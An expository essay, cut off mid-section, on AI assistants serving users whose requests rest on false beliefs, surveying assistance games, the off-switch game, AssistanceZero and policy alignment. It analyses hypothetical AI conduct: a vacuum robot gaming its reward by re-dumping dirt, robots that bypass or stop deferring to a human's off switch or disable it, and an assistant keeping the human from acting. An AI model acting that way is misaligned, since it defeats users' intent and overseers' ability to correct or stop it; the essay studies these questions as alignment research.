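# Helping People Who May Be Mistaken: Assistance Games, Worst-Case Policies and the Gap Between Stated Goals and Actual Preferences

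## How a mistaken belief separates what people ask for from what they want

People decide what to ask an AI assistant for based on what they value and what they believe. If one of those beliefs is false, the request can defeat its own purpose, and an assistant that follows it to the letter can harm the person it serves. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed several ways to handle such requests and disagree about which is right. Philosophers have also discussed this problem in debates about what gives a person a reason to act.

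The philosopher Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, described a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought it odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Yet if he did drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that this was gin would explain the act in the ordinary way. Williams held that a desire gives a person no reason for an act if the desire exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act will serve it. Both conditions apply here. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin involves no error, but the bottle will not satisfy it.

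Suppose we add to Williams's example a robot that mixes drinks and knows what the bottle holds, and the man asks it for a tonic with a measure from that bottle. His stated goal (the instruction, goal or score that a person gives an assistant) is a drink made from the bottle. His actual preferences (what he values in outcomes themselves, apart from his beliefs about how to bring them about) are for gin. The two differ even though the request is clear and the man, as Williams wrote, acts rationally relative to his false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a similar example, in which someone mistakes a bottle of petrol for water, to distinguish subjective reasons, which fit a person's circumstances as that person understands them, from objective reasons, which fit the circumstances as they are.

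Williams's essay went on to argue that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with some motive of theirs. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, counts the essay among the most influential in ethics and holds that its readers have all misunderstood the argument. However that dispute is resolved, the petrol case provides a rough test for a mistaken belief. If someone tells the man what the bottle holds, he will withdraw the request but still want gin.

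The test also limits what an assistant can treat as a mistake. Williams considered a person who needs medicine but has no interest in health. If that indifference persists after reflection and doesn't come from a false belief, he thought, the person has no reason of this kind to take the medicine. An assistant that administered it anyway would be overriding a preference rather than seeing past a mistake. Williams added that we can seldom know that we have met such a person.

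### Which beliefs go wrong

Computer scientists ran into the same gap in the 1980s, when they built programs to answer users' questions. Martha Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986), objected that existing programs were built on the assumption that the user and the system had the same beliefs. On her account, a person has a plan when they intend certain acts, believe they can carry them out, and believe the acts will achieve the goal, even if the plan would not work. In one of her examples, a caller who wants to talk to Kathy asks for the hospital's phone number, unaware that Kathy has already gone home. Giving the number would answer the question correctly but would not help the caller reach Kathy.

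People can also be wrong about what the assistant can do or what it knows. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea and supplies a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves from the cupboard, and make the tea. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot cannot follow the plan, but it can work out that the plan would have produced tea made from the good leaves if the user had been right. It can then look for its own way to that result, though it still has to find out which parts of the result the user cares about. For example, the plan would also have left the ladder beside the cupboard, which presumably doesn't matter to the user.

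A person may know the facts and the assistant well enough and still misjudge what an instruction will produce. In Pollack's example, a computer user wants to keep Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to restrict the file to faculty. The command exists and does what its name suggests, but it won't stop Tom, because he is the system manager and file permissions don't apply to him. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a starker case from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

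These kinds of mistake overlap, since it is also a fact about the world that permissions do not bind the system manager. The distinction matters when the assistant has to decide what to tell the person. In the mail case, Pollack shows that an answerer who knows the setting does not exist should say so and could suggest a directory with a password. If the setting exists but will not stop Tom, the useful reply is the command with a warning about Tom. Pollack's model also assumed that the answerer takes its own beliefs to be complete and correct. She thought this reasonable for a system that answers questions in a narrow domain, but wrote that more general systems would have to drop the assumption and sometimes revise their own beliefs when they found a disagreement. When an assistant's beliefs conflict with the user's, the conflict alone does not show which of them is wrong.

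Several other failures, including slips, look like mistaken beliefs from the outside. Someone who types "left" when they mean "right" has no false belief about the switches and will usually notice the error on rereading the message, whereas someone with a false belief will still think the message is correct. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a later paper on the same problem, excludes slips such as bugs in the user's code.

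Weakness of will differs from mistaken belief, because a man who has resolved to stop drinking and then orders a gin knows what he is ordering. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski grants that it is intuitive for an assistant to filter out short-sightedness and similar errors to find what a person really prefers. He thinks it is much less obvious that the assistant should also filter out the person's beliefs before acting.

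Vague or incomplete instructions are harder to distinguish from mistakes. The user who wanted tea never mentioned good leaves. They may have forgotten, or it may not have occurred to them that the robot might use the stale ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The second explanation involves a belief about what the robot will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody asks for tea made with water, since nobody imagines tea made without it. They therefore expect a question such as "is that all you need?" to fail, because the user will sincerely answer yes.

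Sometimes an answerer cannot connect a request with any purpose. Pollack's example is a person who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head. The answerer can see which false belief would explain the question about the hospital number, but cannot think of one here, so the sensible reply is to ask what the person means.

### Utility, reward and policy

Most of the technical work describes these situations with a few terms from decision theory and game theory. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

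Researchers usually model a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a starting state, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to states and actions, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the total value r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total. A person's mistaken beliefs can be represented as transition probabilities that differ from the real ones. A reward function that would produce the right behaviour in the world the person imagines may then produce something else in the real world.

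When a person and an assistant both act, the assistant's best action depends on what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a best response as the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. To compute one, the assistant needs a human model, which is an assumption about how the person behaves, including when the person is misinformed.

### Two switches and a tank

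Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate the problem with an agent that can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mistakes each switch for the other, so any reward function the supervisor would accept as correct leads the agent to the unsafe state. The tank example adapts their case, but its numbers are not from their paper.

An assistant knows that a left switch drains a tank and a right switch fills it. The user says "press left". With probability p, the user wants the tank full and has confused the switches. Otherwise, the user wants it drained and has not confused them. An outcome the user wants is worth 10, an unwanted one is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can also ask a question first, which subtracts 1 from that value.

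If the assistant presses left, it disappoints the confused user and satisfies the other, so the expected utility is −10p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 20p. Pressing right does the opposite and has an expected utility of 20p − 10. If the assistant asks the right question, it learns what the user wants, presses the correct switch and ends with 10 − 1 = 9, whichever user it has.

| Assistant's choice | User wants the tank full, has confused the switches | User wants the tank drained, has the switches right | Expected utility | Expected utility at p = 0.8 |
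|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left, as the user said | −10 | 10 | 10 − 20p | −6 |
| Press right | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the right question, then act | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At p = 0.8, obeying loses 6 on average, and asking yields 3 more than the best guess without asking. Pressing left is better than asking only if 10 − 20p exceeds 9, so p must be below 0.05. Pressing right is better than asking only if p is above 0.95. A larger penalty for asking narrows the range in which asking is best. With a penalty of 4, that range is only 0.2 to 0.8, and with a penalty of 10, asking is never better than doing nothing.

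Using two thresholds, with a question in between, has a precedent in software design. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut compared the expected utility of acting, doing nothing and asking. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones and acted at high ones, and users could set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz also observed that how bad a wrong intervention is depends on circumstances, such as how deeply the user is absorbed in another task. However, LookOut had to estimate only what the user wanted, not whether the user held a false belief. In the tank example, the user has given a clear order, and the doubt is about the belief behind it.

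An assistant cannot get a figure like 0.8 from the words "press left" alone, because both users say them. It also needs estimates of how often people want the tank drained and how often they confuse the switches. Suppose that of 85 people who use these switches, 80 want the tank full and 5 want it drained, and that one in five of each group confuses the switches. Then 16 people say "press left" by mistake and 4 say it correctly, so p = 16/20 = 0.8. Most of the 85 know which switch is which, but most of those who say "press left" are mistaken, because so few people want an empty tank. An assistant with different estimates would arrive at a different p from the same words.

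Now suppose the assistant cannot ask, because the user has left or there is no time. At p = 0.8, maximising expected utility means pressing right, against the order. A more cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Either switch could produce −10, while doing nothing guarantees 0, so under this rule the assistant presses neither. The difference between the two rules' results depends largely on the size of the possible harm. If an unwanted outcome were worth −90 instead of −10, pressing right at p = 0.8 would have an expected utility of 8 − 18 = −10, and the assistant would do nothing under either rule.

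The values in the row for asking depend on the question. If the assistant asks "which switch?", both users say "left", because the confused user believes that left fills the tank and the other knows that it drains it. The answer leaves p at 0.8, and asking has reduced the value of the assistant's best remaining choice, pressing right, from 6 to 5. "Are you sure?" does no better, since both users are sure. "Should the tank be full?" gets a yes from the confused user and a no from the other, because it asks about the outcome they want rather than the switch they would press. Similarly, the queries that Mechergui and Sreedharan design for their agent are about states that the user wants it to reach or avoid. The assistant could also tell the user that the left switch drains the tank. A user who believes the assistant will correct the order if it needs correcting, but one who distrusts it may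 repeat the order, and the assistant will have learned little.

### Four answers

One approach, which goes back to the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is for the assistant to infer the person's actual preferences and serve them. Both players in these games share a reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Demski proposes policy alignment, in which the assistant does what the person would want it to do, given the person's own beliefs. Under a worst-case policy, the assistant chooses the behaviour with the best guaranteed result across all the responses a mistaken person might make. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's expectation alignment, the assistant aims for the outcomes the person expected the stated goal to produce, and asks about any it cannot work out.

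With the tank and no chance to ask, the assistant presses right at p = 0.8 under the first approach and does nothing under the worst-case policy. The result under policy alignment depends on whether a confused user would want the assistant to rely on its own knowledge of the switches, which the example doesn't specify. Expectation alignment gives the assistant a clear target for each user, but the assistant cannot tell from the order alone which user gave it.

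The four differ first over whose beliefs should govern the assistant's action when it and the person disagree. They also require different kinds of knowledge. To serve preferences that a false belief has hidden, an assistant has to tell the preferences and the belief apart from what people say and do, and how far it can do so is an open question. Errors in the human model can also cause losses. An assistant that takes p to be 0.8 when it is 0.2 will press right, expecting to gain 6, and lose 6 on average, where obedience would have gained 6. And if the person's confusion suits the assistant's plan, the assistant may have no incentive to clear it up.

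## Assistance games: acting on the person's actual preferences

People usually want an assistant because it knows or can do something they can't. A patient might ask a pharmacist for a medicine that reacts badly with one they already take. The patient wants to get better, and the pharmacist's extra knowledge helps only if it can change what the patient takes home. The case for serving actual preferences extends this reasoning to AI systems. The assistant should use the best information available to maximise what the person values in outcomes, whether or not the person has that information.

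The assistant cannot observe the person's values directly, so it treats what the person says and does as evidence about those values. A request is often strong evidence, and in ordinary cases the assistant carries it out. It departs from the request only when a different preference better explains what the person said. Treating requests as evidence also gives the assistant a reason to ask questions, since the answers can improve its estimate of what the person wants, whereas a system that takes its goal as settled has no use for them.

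In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. They propose giving the machine one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, and having it learn what that reward is. This differs from copying the human's desires. A robot that learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should bring them coffee rather than want some itself.

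### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human does a_H and the robot does a_R
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this human values
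- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know (the common prior)
- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a first state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice, and the state then changes according to T. θ can be a single number or something much larger, such as the set of tests that a finished program has to pass.

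The robot keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible θ. To learn from the human's action it also needs a human model, π_H(a_H | s, θ), the probability that a human with reward parameter θ does a_H in state s. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ)

The sign ∝ means the robot rescales the results so they add up to 1. Probability rises for values of θ that made the action likely and falls for the others.

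Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the update with a game about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot starts with every θ equally likely and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Because it has no further chance to learn, it does best to act as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

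In a longer game, the robot has to weigh an action's reward against what the action could reveal about θ. Its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose agent cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is θ. If the human's policy is fixed, the human becomes part of the robot's environment, and finding the robot's best response is equivalent to solving that POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit this result to Shah and colleagues in *AssistanceZero*.

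Finding the best pair of policies for both players is harder. For general cooperative games, where each player has private observations, known methods take doubly exponential time. In CIRL, however, θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and gives each of them a rule for choosing the next action. The coordinator faces a POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and the resulting pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The problem can still be very hard, because the coordinator chooses among rules rather than single actions. They also concede that nobody can program a human to follow their half of a joint plan.

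### Why teaching beats acting alone

A human who knows the robot is learning from her can do better than acting as if it weren't there. Suppose that in the office-supplies game she makes two of whichever item she values more, and the robot expects this. With θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, so she makes two, worth 1.02 to her. The robot learns only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her total rises from 46.92 to 51.

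Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by fifty of each is always worth 51. One of each is therefore better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, which is the range the paper gives for the best joint solution. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the person they observe is acting optimally on their own. The example shows that a person who wants such a system to learn well has a reason to violate this assumption.

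The same paper tested this in simulation, with a robot that first watched a human move around a grid and then took over. One simulated human went straight for the highest reward, and the robot learned where that spot was but little else. The other chose a route meant to inform the robot, which passed through both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the informative route. It also learned most from that route when it assumed the human was rational to an intermediate degree. If the robot assumes the human acts randomly, it learns nothing from the route, and if it assumes the human is perfectly rational, many values of θ are consistent with the same route.

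### Where a mistaken belief gets in

In the standard game, the human knows θ, knows how the world works, and can infer what the robot has learned so far. Each of these assumptions can fail if the human has a false belief.

Whether the human knows θ depends partly on how the designer defines it. Bernard Williams describes a man who likes gin and wants to drink from a bottle of petrol because he thinks it contains gin. If θ can describe only acts, such as drinking from this bottle, the man's mistake becomes part of his apparent preferences, and no later evidence will separate the two. Defining θ in terms of outcomes avoids this, because the man knows that he likes gin. It doesn't help someone who is wrong about which outcomes they would like, such as a traveller who expects to enjoy a hotel and won't. The traveller acts on an estimate of θ, and the robot has to treat it as an estimate.

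Knowledge of the world enters the game through a single T, which a human who plans well uses to plan. A robot that assumes the man in Williams's example plans this way will infer that he knows what the bottle holds and, because he asked for it anyway, that he wants petrol. It will pour him the petrol even if its Bayesian arithmetic is faultless and its factual knowledge is complete.

The human can track the robot's belief because she knows the prior and sees everything the robot sees. Real users have to guess what the robot believes. Someone who thinks a household robot already knows she takes no sugar won't mention it, and the robot may read her silence as indifference.

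The repair is to make the likelihood of a request depend on the person's beliefs as well as on their preferences. Let m stand for a possible set of beliefs, about the world and about the assistant. The assistant then keeps a joint belief over θ and m:

b′(θ, m) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ, m) · b(θ, m)

Summing over every m gives the probability of each θ. The assistant uses the person's beliefs only in this step, to work out why the person acted as they did. When it chooses its own action, it uses the transition probabilities it thinks are correct. Whether an assistant can infer m and θ together from behaviour alone is a separate, hard problem.

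In the tank example, the left switch drains the tank. An assistant that assumes everyone knows the switches gives probability 0 to hearing "press left" from a user who wants the tank full. When it hears "press left", it becomes certain that the user wants the tank drained and presses left, expecting 10. But one user in five confuses the switches, so the probability of hearing "press left" is 0.2 from a user who wants the tank full and 0.8 from one who wants it drained. Since 80 of the 85 users want it full, the corrected update gives the earlier probability of 0.8 that this user does too, and the assistant presses right.

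An assistant could reach the same figure by assuming that users know the switches but say the wrong word one time in five. The two models give the same probability after a single request but different probabilities when the user repeats it. If errors are slips, each repetition is fresh evidence. The probability that the user wants the tank full falls to 0.5 after a second "press left" and to 0.2 after a third, at which point the assistant presses left. A user with a false belief will say "left" every time, so repetition adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.8. The difference matters because research on assistance games commonly represents human error as noise. The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially with their value.

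### The off-switch game

An assistant that will act against an order might also resist being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a game with one decision for each player. The robot can carry out a plan, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. The plan is worth U to the human, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0. The robot has only a probability distribution for U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the standard way to analyse such a game is to let chance draw U from a distribution that both players know, so this game has a common prior too.

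*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a robot assistant, is thinking of booking Alice an expensive hotel and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob proposes the booking and waits, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and accepts, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than booking without asking because Alice refuses whenever the hotel's value to her would be negative.

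Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. They compare the result to the theorem that a rational agent never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it decides. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If Rob's range for the hotel runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human might wrongly override it.

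Real people do make wrong decisions. The paper models them with a human who lets a plan of value U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with E[π′(U)], the average slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the plan's real value. In the second term, Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and |μ| is how much the robot expects that guess to matter. As β grows, approval becomes more random, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the robot prefers to act on its best guess whenever it has a clear one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes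 right, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

Designers can restore the robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain, but extra uncertainty eventually makes the robot less useful. The paper considers a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Its average value to customers is highest when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. The loss from excess uncertainty is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

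The noisy human in this model errs mostly when little is at stake. Someone with a false belief can be just as wrong when the stakes are high. The man who mistakes petrol for gin, for example, would approve the drink without hesitation. Approval might even fall as the plan's real value rises, and the paper shows that if this happens on average, waiting is never the robot's best choice. In the tank example, if the assistant announces "I will press right", both kinds of user refuse, because both asked for left. Waiting is then worth 0, while pressing right immediately is worth 6. If it announces "I will fill the tank", the confused user accepts and the other refuses, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better than acting immediately here only when the assistant asks for approval of an outcome the user isn't mistaken about.

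### Objections to the guarantee

The incentive to wait also depends on the robot's prior. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which Neth cites on this point, objects that the incentive can vanish when the robot's model is misspecified. In Russell's hotel example, suppose Rob's designers gave it a prior that puts the hotel's value to Alice between 10 and 60, when the real value is −20. Rob then assigns zero probability to her disliking the hotel. It expects booking to be worth 35, and waiting to be worth the same if Alice never errs. If she wrongly refuses even 1% of the time, its estimate for waiting falls to 34.65 and Rob books. If Rob did wait and she refused, it could explain her refusal only as an error.

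Neth's own objections are that the robot may not meet the conditions of the theorem about free information. The theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility. Some other decision theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or use ranges of probabilities when the evidence doesn't support exact ones, and such agents sometimes have reason to refuse information. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that an advanced system would, like a person, allow for the possibility that its own reasoning might fail. Any such allowance creates situations in which it would prefer not to learn.

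He then drops the assumption that the robot learns the human's real preference. Alice's answer is now wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob misheard, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If the hotel's value to Alice ranges from −10 to 90, there is a 0.9 chance that she likes it, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and a 0.1 chance that she dislikes it, in which case it is worth −5 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε. Booking outright is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob would still accept Alice's opinion as information if it were free to ignore her, but in the game deferring means doing what she decides.

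That threshold depends on how sure Rob was to begin with. With Russell's original range of −40 to 60, waiting is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob defers as long as Alice's answers are wrong less than about 31% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that the incentive to defer weakens as human error increases, so the two papers agree about the mathematics but differ over what the game achieves. Neth objects that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but once signals can mislead, they have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

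Neth considers several replies. Designers could avoid decision theories that make agents refuse information, but many people are averse to risk and ambiguity, and he considers it a serious drawback if their assistants cannot be. Designers could also build robots that ignore the possibility of misleading signals, but robots that understood human psychology so poorly would do badly at many real tasks. Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that nobody has shown this, and that a single failure could be irreversible. It could also be argued that a robot that is probably right should not always defer to someone who is probably wrong. Neth accepts this if the robot's prior is reasonable, but objects that a robot with a strange prior will reason in the same way.

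That last exchange is the most relevant to mistaken requests. The man with the petrol is better off if the robot doesn't do as he says. An assistant that serves people's actual preferences must sometimes disobey them, and the safety of doing so depends on the quality of its prior and its human model. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

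### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the computer game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block. Only the human sees the plan of the house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

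A standard reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward signal was too noisy. It depended partly on the human's actions, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point, so the assistant mostly learned to avoid placing blocks. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly, but warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

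The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and pick a good one. In tests on unfamiliar houses, a simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 placing and breaking actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the human needed 158 actions and the pair completed 79.8% of the house. The assistant built 27% of the house.

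Designing the simulated human took as much care as designing the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them with a human helper, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and worked too fast, completing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, and they finished at most 41% in that time. The best compromise, piKL, searches for rewarding actions while staying close to the imitation model. The version trained on all the recordings reached 75% after ten minutes.

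Using this model, *AssistanceZero* compared the new assistant with two others. The first was trained only to predict human actions and represents autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot. The second was trained further to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example answers.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
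| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero showed several behaviours it had not been specifically trained for. For example, when it had built walls one block too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

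This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large set of goals and real users. It provides little evidence about users with false beliefs, because the participants could see the plan as a transparent overlay and knew the rules of the game. The paper's proposal for language models is more relevant to such users. A coding assistant could earn its reward from tests that the user cannot see, which would give it a reason to look for bugs that the user has missed.

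### When the person has to know how the assistant reads them

Teaching works only if the person has a fair idea of how the assistant will interpret the lesson. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much can depend on this, using the example of a robot that helps a human finish a small block structure. Two blocks remain, and each of them places one. The human wants either both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. If she wants both at the side, she must put hers there, but if she wants one in each place, she can start by putting hers in either, since the robot could add the other.

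Now suppose the robot assumes the human chooses as if she were alone. When it sees her put a block at the side, its probability for "both at the side" rises from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), no matter how rational it assumes she is. If b was below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, and the robot puts its own block on top. If she starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, so she gets the mixed structure either way.

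In their method, a more sophisticated robot assumes that the human expects to deal with the simpler one, and works out what the human would do to steer it. Someone who wants both blocks at the side still starts at the side, but someone who wants the mixed structure now has a slight reason to start on top, where the simpler robot is less likely to misunderstand. Each first move therefore identifies one goal, so the more sophisticated robot is certain of the goal after seeing it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible joint play if every goal has its own signalling action, if signalling leaves the human no worse off, and in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. Checking the conditions and computing the solution takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

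Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on this block example, without human participants. The method also requires the signals to mean the same thing to the user and the robot. A user who wants the mixed structure and doesn't know about the convention may start at the side, since both starts look equally good to her. The robot will then be certain that she wants both blocks there and will finish the wrong structure, whereas a simpler robot that began with b below 1/3 would have finished the right one. In response to such worries, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that their robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. But people get that control only if they know, or soon discover, how the robot will interpret their actions.

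The two players can also learn a common code as they play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats for T rounds (here T is a number, not the transition function) in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The preferences can change in any way between rounds, as long as they don't depend on earlier play. They measure success by regret, the gap between what the players earned and a benchmark based on the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

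Even with only ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ possible pairs, or about 30 billion. The paper gives efficient algorithms and compares their reward with a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward. Over T rounds, total regret against this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the players start with a shared rule for translating sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows only as about T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the best pair's reward unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

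Here the human has to follow an algorithm as well. She works out a good joint plan from past preferences and plays her half of it, changing plans rarely enough for the assistant to catch up. The two therefore don't need a common language at the start, but the human still has to know the reward function and her own θ in every round. A user with a false belief about what the actions do would compute the wrong plan and then teach the assistant to cooperate with it.

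Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop the assumption that the human knows what the robot has learned. Their simulated human keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes. After each robot action, she gives more weight to the guesses that would have made that action likely, then uses the updated estimate to choose her own next action. In a cooking game and a grid game, each repeated ten times, robots paired with this human learned her preferences better than robots using three earlier methods.

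In a further test, the human started with a wrong estimate of the robot's belief, and Li and colleagues varied how rationally she chose. At the lowest setting, 0.5, she acted almost at random and her estimate never settled. At 1, 5 and 10, it came to match the robot's belief after about 260, 140 and 80 steps respectively. Yet the robot ended up with a better grasp of her preferences at 5 than at 10, so knowing the robot's belief was not enough for her to bring it into line with her preferences. She corrects her estimate over time, but the robot makes no allowance for her error. When it updates on her actions, it uses its own belief in place of her estimate, so it misreads her actions for as long as that estimate is wrong.

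## Policy alignment: acting as the person would want, given their own beliefs

An assistant that has learned exactly what a person values still has to predict the results of its actions, and the person may predict different results. Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* is about this kind of disagreement. Demski had told Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that an agent could learn your utility function, try to maximise it and still not be perfectly aligned with you, and Armstrong challenged him to write up examples. *Policy Alignment* gives examples and sketches a different rule for the assistant, which came out of a conversation between Demski and Andrew Critch.

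### Two rules that differ in one term

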